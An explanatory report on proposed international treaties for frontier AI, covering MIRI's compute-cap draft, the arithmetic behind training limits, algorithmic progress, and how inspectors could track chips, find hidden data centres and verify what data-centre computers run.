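A deal between Washington and Beijing would leave other governments exposed to risks they had no part in controlling. According to The Straits Times, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he endorsed the September call because those risks cross borders, and that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries. Many have had no part in making the existing rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

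These governments also worry about who will benefit. An agreement that let only the two leaders build the most powerful models could improve safety but still leave everyone else dependent on them. The September call includes a request for scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region, which partly addresses this concern, but no commitment to provide money or computing power.

Some smaller states are working independently with one of the two powers. China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting multilateral rules on military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. John Gong, an economist in Beijing quoted in the article, said European states lack the resources to lead in advanced AI but do not want others to set the rules for it without them.

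A two-power deal would probably be easier to reach than a global treaty, and it could be a first step towards one. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. Other governments then pressed for stronger promises on civilian technology and disarmament, and won some of them before they signed.

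## What would a treaty on frontier AI limit?

A treaty on frontier AI could commit governments to four main kinds of action: warning each other about dangerous incidents, testing models before companies release them, banning particular uses or abilities (often called red lines), or stopping anyone from training models above a certain size. One treaty could combine several of these measures, which take effect at different moments and differ widely in cost.

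| Design | What a state would promise | What would trigger the duty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | To warn other states of serious incidents | An accident or a near miss | Revealing weaknesses and abilities |
| Common testing | To block models that fail agreed tests | A model ready for use | Delay, and access for outside testers |
| Red lines | To forbid certain uses or abilities | A forbidden act, or signs of a forbidden ability | Small for most uses, larger for abilities with civilian value |
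| Cap or halt | To forbid training above a set amount of compute | A planned training run | The benefits of more capable models |

Only the cap is sure to take effect before a dangerous model exists.

### Warnings and tests

Governments might model the wording of a duty to notify on the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. The convention applies when an accident releases, or may release, radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger another country. The government concerned must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It doesn't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI.

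A treaty could also require notice before anything goes wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has published a full draft treaty on advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also describes one path towards it. At an early stage, the United States and China would tell each other in advance about training runs and releases above agreed sizes. Once a year they would confidentially report what their most important systems can do and where their data centres are. They would not share their algorithms or their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These reports would not stop anyone from building anything, but later inspectors could check them.

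Amodei's November principles include tests, audits and embedded evaluators. The most detailed recent proposal for testing is for American law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. These rules would cover models used only inside a laboratory, which the EU's AI Act may not.

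A treaty would require each government to pass a similar law and accept the same tests. Rival governments may not want to share their best tests, because a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains some of the knowledge it is meant to guard. Testing delays a company by a few months if its model passes, but if the model fails and the company can't fix it, the company loses everything it spent on training.

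### Red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international bans by the end of 2026. By early December 2026 governments had not done so.

Governments can most easily accept bans on particular uses. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China begin by promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections. States made a comparable promise in 1995, when they banned laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. That wording leaves armies free to use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distance. Similar wording would not work for general-purpose AI models, because developers do not design them for any one task. A treaty would have to forbid either the act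 itself, such as attacking a power grid, or models capable of it.

Abilities are harder to define. MIRI's draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, the ban therefore depends on things inspectors can measure, such as compute. Any law that bans superintelligence by name faces the same difficulty, including the American bill from Sanders and Casar. The journalist Maura Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would make the ban permanent and create a federal department to police the industry.

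### MIRI's cap on training

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies the draft treaty on the grounds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed that states regulate AI development above one level of compute and forbid it above a higher one. MIRI's draft has a similar structure but adds a limit for models that already exist.

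| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times higher, and developers that cross it only take on extra duties. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve.

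The draft also covers chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would hand over a register of these clusters with their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models, but they would have to accept monitoring. Inspectors may not be able to find chips that a government leaves off the register.

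A technical body could grant exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medicine and other uses it considered safe, even for runs above the cap. The United States and China could each veto its decisions. The treaty would have no end date, and the halt might last for decades. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines.

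### What 10²⁴ FLOP means in chips

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that training uses 40% of this capacity. In a day of 86,400 seconds, one chip performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

To reach the cap, a developer therefore needs

10²⁴ ÷ (3.46 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
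|---|---|
| 16 | About five years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | About seven hours |

The cap and the chip rule support each other, because someone training a model on 16 chips, the largest cluster exempt from registration, would need about five years to reach the forbidden level. Scher and colleagues estimate only two years, because they assume the chips run at 50% of capacity and use a less precise number format that they process twice as fast. A treaty would have to state its assumptions, since the margin of safety changes so much with them.

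A large data centre could break the cap within a day, but training a model with a hundred times as much compute, 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 100,000 chips about a month. If a government expelled the inspectors, other states might therefore have only weeks to respond. Under the draft, states accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give states perhaps a decade or more of warning, according to Scher and colleagues, but would also end most uses of existing AI.

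### How better algorithms weaken the cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years, a developer that stayed just under the 10²⁴ FLOP cap could build a model that would take 27 times as much compute today (3 × 3 × 3), or about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

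In a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, though their data were consistent with anything from five to 14 months. At those rates, the compute needed would fall over three years by a factor of between about six and 150.

| Compute needed halves every | Gain each year | Gain after three years |
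|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | About 150 times |

The average may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a low cap would weaken more slowly than the table suggests. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. AI that helps with AI research could raise that rate further. A cap on training also doesn't stop people from getting more out of a finished model, for instance by letting it calculate for longer before it answers.

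### Can the limits keep up?

The simplest answer is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years to hold AI's abilities steady. The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one, and powerful home computers would soon exceed it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering the thresholds can therefore work for a few years, but not indefinitely if algorithms keep improving quickly.

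A treaty could instead limit what models can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards may be too late because someone could already have copied the model file. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested basing common benchmarks partly on perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. This could help because developers can track perplexity during training and stop at an agreed level. Perplexity would also reflect better algorithms, since a model that learns more from the same amount of computation predicts text better.

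But a perplexity score depends on which text the testers choose, and a developer could cheat by training on it. Developers also make models more capable by rewarding them for solving problems, which may not improve their predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity would work better as a warning sign than as the legal limit.

MIRI's draft relies mainly on restricting research. It would control or ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on training a model across many small sites, and work on better AI chips. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Studies of particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. But a method discovered while training a medical model may also improve a general one, so officials would have to judge many projects case by case.

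The United States has tried something similar with nuclear weapons. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about them secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violated free speech. AI researchers publish far more of their work than bomb designers did, and a ban would have to suppress methods that thousands of people already partly understand.

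Existing models create a newer problem for the research ban. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, AI systems did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the development of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But if AI has since begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei argues, a data centre that only runs existing models could be doing forbidden research. Inspectors would then have to check what people were using the models for, which is far more intrusive than counting training operations.

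### Conditional pauses and a shared laboratory

A halt could be temporary and begin at an agreed level of ability rather than a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI proposes that developers stop at each such level until they can show that their safeguards are good enough for the next one. Its first condition is that they can reliably monitor what a model does. The company cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in training as a reason for common standards. It addressed its proposal to other developers, but states could write the same conditions into a treaty.

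Other conditions are harder to meet. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for several years of success in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

Whatever condition the treaty sets for lifting the limits, someone must decide whether developers have met it, and the voting rule could matter as much as the condition. If the limits stay until the United States and China both agree to lift them, either government can prolong them, but if they expire unless both renew them, either can end them. A government will probably prefer the first rule if it expects to be behind at the time of the vote, and the second if it expects to be ahead.

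Another group of researchers proposes halting the training of new frontier models for about ten years, in a working paper of October 2026 described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train such models to making chips designed only to run existing ones. People could keep using today's AI, and violations would become harder as the supply of training chips stopped growing. But the chips already in data centres could still train models, so states would have to remove or monitor them.

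Governments could also develop advanced AI together and forbid everyone else to do so. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a "Multinational AGI Consortium", a single secure laboratory whose member states would share the benefits. This would remove the race between countries without giving up on more capable AI. But it would concentrate a great deal of power in one institution, and a thief or a hostile government would have only one place to break into. Scher and colleagues object that an international laboratory would have no better method than a company for aligning a superintelligence, although they would consider a jointly monitored project once alignment research had matured.

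A dispute over who must act first could also prevent agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was operating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. China might similarly refuse to stop its own projects while American companies kept their best models.

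### The case for and against a halt

Supporters of a halt argue that humanity might not survive a failure, so it can't learn by trial and error. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. These probabilities are personal judgements. The argument also depends on how much of the danger a halt would remove. If a halt merely moved the work to secret laboratories, it might remove none of the danger or even add to it.

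Inspections that ruled out secret projects would address Amodei's fear that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but they would not resolve his deeper disagreement with MIRI, which is about alignment. He believes developers can build AI safely and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas MIRI thinks even five years might not be enough.

A halt would also hold back medicine. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. MIRI's exceptions for medicine would preserve some of this benefit, but not discoveries that depend on AI's general ability. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, credits unreleased models with solving hundreds of open mathematical problems, but complains that the promised cures have not arrived. It suggests that developers use at least 75% of their computing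 power to serve users. One estimate puts the current share below 40%. This change would direct AI towards useful work without stopping progress, but it would not limit the total computing power used for development. A company that now uses 60% of its computing power for development could do as much under a 25% limit once its data centres had grown 2.4 times.

Enforcing MIRI's draft treaty would mean registering chips, inspecting training data, interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. A government could use these powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that danger but argue that a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a greater threat to freedom. That argument will convince only people who think such a system is likely. Limiting inspections to large data centres would reduce the intrusion but leave out much of the research the treaty is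 meant to stop.

A cap favors companies that already have larger models. A treaty could reduce this advantage by requiring them to sell access on fair terms. Publishing the weights would spread the benefits further, but nobody can recall a published model. MIRI's draft accepts that people will keep using these models and aims only to prevent large improvements, by limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in about six months. A cap on training will come too late if someone publishes a dangerous model before the treaty takes effect.

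Many people doubt that superintelligence is near, or that present methods will ever produce it. If they are right, a halt begun now could sacrifice decades of benefits to prevent something that was not about to happen. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that waiting is also risky, because within a few years better algorithms and chips could make superintelligence possible with so little equipment that nobody could monitor a ban. A doubter could still support registering chips and reporting large training runs now, because these measures are far less burdensome than a halt and would keep one possible if the evidence changed.

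## Could inspectors find the chips and data centres?

A government that wanted to exceed a cap on training would need many chips, and it might not declare them all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into checking that declared data centres are doing what their owners report and checking that nobody is running large undeclared ones. Perfect monitoring of declared sites would achieve little if a government could easily hide another, because it would cheat wherever it was less likely to be caught.

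Inspectors can look for undeclared chips by following each chip from the factory or by searching for the buildings, electricity and people that a hidden data centre needs.

### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the chips' finest features, and three companies make most of the fast memory the chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that with so few factories, inspectors could track every new chip, and states could halt production wherever tracking was impossible.

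| Step | What inspectors could count | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Silicon entering the factory and working chips leaving it | Working chips recorded as defective |
| Assembly | Serial numbers of chips and servers | Forged serial numbers |
| Sale and export | Invoices and customs records | Front companies that resell the chips |
| Installation | Chips in each declared data centre | Chips at undeclared sites |
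| Resale or disposal | Transfers and destroyed chips | Chips reported as scrapped but still in use |

Inspectors could compare these records. If a factory received enough memory for 100,000 chips but reported making 80,000, they would ask where the rest of the memory went.

They would not need to see every chip. Baker and colleagues suggest picking chips at random and confirming where they are and who owns them. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

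1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 100,000 of them. Inspectors who checked 50 registered chips at random would discover this more than 99% of the time. If the country had moved only 1,000, they would discover it about 5% of the time, and would need to check about 3,000 chips for a 95% chance. These checks would not reveal chips that were never registered.

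Chips could also help confirm their own location. MIRI describes a method in which several servers send a chip a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip had not left Malaysia for northern China, but not which building it was in. The owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. However, the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a well-equipped state could extract the key from today's chips and use it to reply from another device. Inspectors could start counting chips in person almost immediately, but reliable location checks need more secure hardware.

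### How much could a government hide?

In 2025 the Colossus data centre in Memphis, built by the AI company xAI, used about 300 megawatts (MW) for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 100,000 hidden chips would need 150 MW, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes, but 1,000 chips would need only 1.5 MW.

The table uses these figures and the earlier assumption that an H100 runs at 40% of its capacity. MIRI's draft treaty would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would cap it at 10²⁷.

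| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | 9½ months | About 790 years |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size usually has cooling towers or chillers that look too large for its fairly small building. At 1 MW it can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW it fits in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from one test of a program that classifies buildings, which recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a government could also disguise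 a larger site.

A government could therefore break MIRI's cap in a month with a thousand hidden chips at a site that satellites would probably miss. It would have to hide nearly 80,000 chips to break a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. The higher cap would be much easier to police, but it would permit a thousand times as much training. Lowering either cap to keep up with better algorithms would make violations harder to find.

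### Power, heat and people

Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws a fairly steady amount of power all day, while most businesses use less at night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories show the same steady pattern, however. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A state could also keep a data centre out of these records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce more than 100 MW.

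Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the owner has to release somewhere. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared imaging as a promising way to find concealed data centres, but notes that a large body of water could absorb the heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that heat would seldom reveal an underwater site unless the water was shallow and calm.

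Maintenance would be a bigger obstacle to hiding a data centre underwater. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such problems by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building. They also note that an underwater site would require specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships, which other countries can watch.

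Workers may reveal a secret AI project that satellite images don't show. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta listed 529 to Llama 3. If a secret project needs 200 people and each has an independent 0.5% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. With 20 people, it is 10%. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people such a project needs, although someone would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

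### Chips that have already gone missing

American export controls show how hard it is to keep track of chips after they are sold. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power.

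Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined the results. It first added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists described, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It then multiplied the probable number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. CNAS (2025), an American security research institute, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered the data unreliable.

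Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Inspectors could routinely check for such gaps.

Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China. A treaty could require China to find and register them. But if the Chinese government wanted to keep a secret reserve, it could start with chips that foreign governments have already lost track of.

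Many legally sold chips are also hard to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them, but place only 15% in a particular building. They expect further work to trace many of the 4.5 million not yet linked to an owner, leaving perhaps a million untraced. The total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that correcting one accounting error in April removed about a million H100-equivalents, enough to fill ten 100,000-chip data centres.

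Today's untracked chips will matter less over time if states soon start registering new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total grows at the same rate, today's chips will make up about 16% of it in two years (1 ÷ 2.5²). If states wait two years to start a register, they will have about six times as much computing power to trace. If a treaty stopped chip production, the old chips would remain a much larger share of the total.

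China's own chips do not appear in the records of TSMC or Nvidia, so inspectors would need Beijing to let them into Chinese factories. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that export controls on chipmaking machines make large-scale production more expensive in China, and that Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex. Inspectors would therefore probably know which factories to visit.

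### Training spread over many sites

A developer could split a training run among a hundred sites with 1,000 chips each. The sites would use 150 MW in total, but each would use only 1.5 MW and could pass for an ordinary business. This would make the project harder for satellites and inspectors to find. It would not make the project legal under Baker and colleagues' proposal, which would count all the chips that one organisation controls as a single cluster, wherever they are.

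A cheat who splits a run across sites must send data over long distances, which can slow training, and must find builders and technicians for each site. Factory records would still show that 100,000 chips were missing, however small the buildings that housed them. Factory tracking would no longer help if developers could train dangerous models on ordinary home computers, because it would cover only specialised AI chips.

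### Combining imperfect methods

A 2024 survey by Wasil and colleagues describes ten ways to detect forbidden AI training or data centres. States could use five without the suspect's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Another three involve inspecting data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The remaining two would require chips that report their location or any forbidden use.

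Later proposals add tracking from the production line, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices attached to chips and checks on where AI researchers work. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the 2024 survey, and found that they focus more on monitoring declared sites than on finding hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues organise verification into six layers, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement if states fully developed it.

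| Layer | How it would work | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | The clearest view, but today's chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | Possible on existing chips, but the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters compare power use with reported work | Possible on existing chips, but imprecise |
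| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Almost ready to use, but a small, loyal group might keep a secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Simple, but skilled liars may succeed |
| National intelligence | States use spies and intercepted messages | Possible without permission, but hard for other countries to check |

The first three layers mainly concern what declared chips compute. They would need help from factory tracking, or from chips and servers that block forbidden work, to deal with hidden sites. Baker and colleagues consider satellites and searches for hidden sites useful only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. Their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI. Until researchers make substantial progress, however, a state could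 probably get around the hardware checks.

Several weak methods together may still be enough to deter cheating. If satellites, power records and insiders each had an independent 20% chance of revealing a site, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. This is above the 40% needed in the original detection example. But the methods are not fully independent, because a small site with few employees is harder to find with any of them.

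### Who would do the inspecting?

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI versions of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to check nuclear programmes, and discusses three in detail. It rates a public database of news, company statements and shipping records as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without a government's permission. Voluntary reports from companies get a medium rating. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand it. MIRI's proposed register of chips would be a similar inventory, but a treaty could create a body with that power.

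In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new organisation that would work with industry as the OPCW does. Like the network of 337 facilities that monitors for nuclear tests, it would collect data continuously, in this case on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would regularly visit the largest data centres and could visit other sites when the data looked suspicious.

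Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so governments would not have to make the accusations they have avoided under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An automatic trigger could also produce many false alarms, because heavy electricity use usually has a legitimate explanation. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of sites each month, it would trigger ten unnecessary inspections a month among 1,000 large sites, but 300 among 30,000 smaller ones. The OPCW has only about 100 inspectors. Hiring enough people who understand AI would also be difficult, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

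The choice of inspectors may depend on how many countries join. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties between two countries used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties among many countries used an international body nearly half the time. A first agreement between the United States and China might therefore rely on American and Chinese inspectors. They could draw on their governments' intelligence, but their hosts would be more likely to suspect them of spying than international inspectors.

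## Could inspectors tell what the chips are computing?

In September 2026 David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, argued against a deal with China to slow AI development. He said that, unlike with the Soviet Union in the Cold War, it would be impossible to verify whether China was keeping its word. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press.

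The superpowers did not trust each other in the Cold War either, and they agreed to limit their missiles only once satellites let each side check on the other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) compares three types of nuclear agreement with possible rules for AI, and concludes that preparation could make the foreseeable problems of checking AI no harder than those nuclear negotiators have managed before. To prepare, researchers would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to start an incomplete inspection system early so that they could close its gaps quickly later.

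China has its own doubts about the United States. An account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after Washington had shown that safety rules also worked on American companies. Any inspection system would therefore have to convince both governments.

Verification would not have to be perfect. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that states should aim to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that they prefer to comply. In the earlier detection example, a 40% chance of being caught was enough. Sacks's objection is strong if inspectors can learn almost nothing about the work inside a data centre, but much weaker if they can catch a reasonable proportion of violations.

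### What inspectors could check today

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated that states would need about five years of serious effort to make data-centre computation verifiable. They made four pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms might quickly increase what each chip could achieve, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. A system that worked under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

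Sacks was therefore right about existing equipment, but equipment that could tell inspectors what the chips are computing may still be built. The five years are an expert judgement rather than a schedule, and Harack and colleagues say that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without political will.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic. It lists several things that inspectors could verify now or soon, including how much compute a developer has and how the developer divides it between training and running models. One method it suggests, an audit by people, requires some access and trust. Such an audit may be enough for a cooperative company, but Harack and colleagues were asking what would convince a rival state.

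How much inspectors need to know also depends on the rule. For a cap on training, they mainly need to count operations. But Wagman wants states to slow down when agreed warning signs appear, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. To check for such signs, inspectors would need to know which models were running and what those models were doing.

Cankaya (2026) argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that totals are not enough to catch secret AI development. He wants evidence that can identify every run of a model. Cankaya works at MIRI, which also published the draft treaty with a cap on training. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper replied that a first system only needs to produce enough signal to raise a warning. A cruder system would be faster to install, but it would leave inspectors with more suspicions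 they could not settle.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* explains that some tools can check several rules while others suit only one. The company, which is building such tools, says it needs governments and AI developers to decide which claims matter most.

### From the cable to the closed room

Cankaya's system has a prover, the side showing that it complies, and a verifier, the side checking. He assumes that the prover may be a government working with all its companies to break the rules, and that the verifier may be a government trying to steal the prover's models.

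Suppose a bank employee asks an AI model about a planned merger. The question enters a group of servers through an optical cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A device called a network tap copies everything that passes through the cable. It sends the verifier hashes of the copied data rather than the copy itself, which would reveal the bank's plans.

A hash is a short string of characters that a formula computes from a piece of data. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work out the data from its hash or find other data with the same hash. The hash therefore commits the prover to the data without revealing it, which is called a cryptographic commitment. The prover keeps the original data and a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.

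Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the prover for the data behind them. The prover feeds the data into a closed facility inside its own data centre, where computers recalculate the hashes. If the data is missing or its hashes don't match, the prover fails the check.

The computers then rerun the employee's question through the model the prover says it used and compare the result with the recorded answer. If the prover secretly used a different model, the results should differ. Other software checks whether the model was on an approved list and whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose. If they find no problems, the verifier learns only that these hashes passed.

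The results have to match exactly, which is hard because AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The prover therefore has to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chip processed together.

Training is harder to record than the use of a finished model. A few hundred chips can answer questions as a self-contained group, so the taps need to cover only the cables leaving that group. A training run may use a whole data centre, and its chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors would have to treat the entire cluster as one group or tap its much faster internal cables, and engineers are still testing whether they can tap those cables reliably. This gap matters because the strictest treaty proposals are mainly about training.

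### Computers that only one side trusts

Neither government could be sure that a chip made by the other had no hidden functions. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts, and that inspectors would almost certainly miss the change even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

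Cankaya avoids the problem by using at least three sets of computers in the closed facility. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. All of them receive the same data, and no result leaves the facility unless their outputs match. The outputs would differ if the prover had rigged its computer to approve forbidden work, or if the verifier's computer had been set up to hide a secret in its report.

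Cankaya also describes a way to use fast chips that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer gives such a chip the question but not the recorded answer, so the chip can't fake a match.

Both sides would need to inspect only a few simple parts, such as the splitters that copy light from one glass fibre into two. These parts contain no software or circuits that could hide a malicious program.

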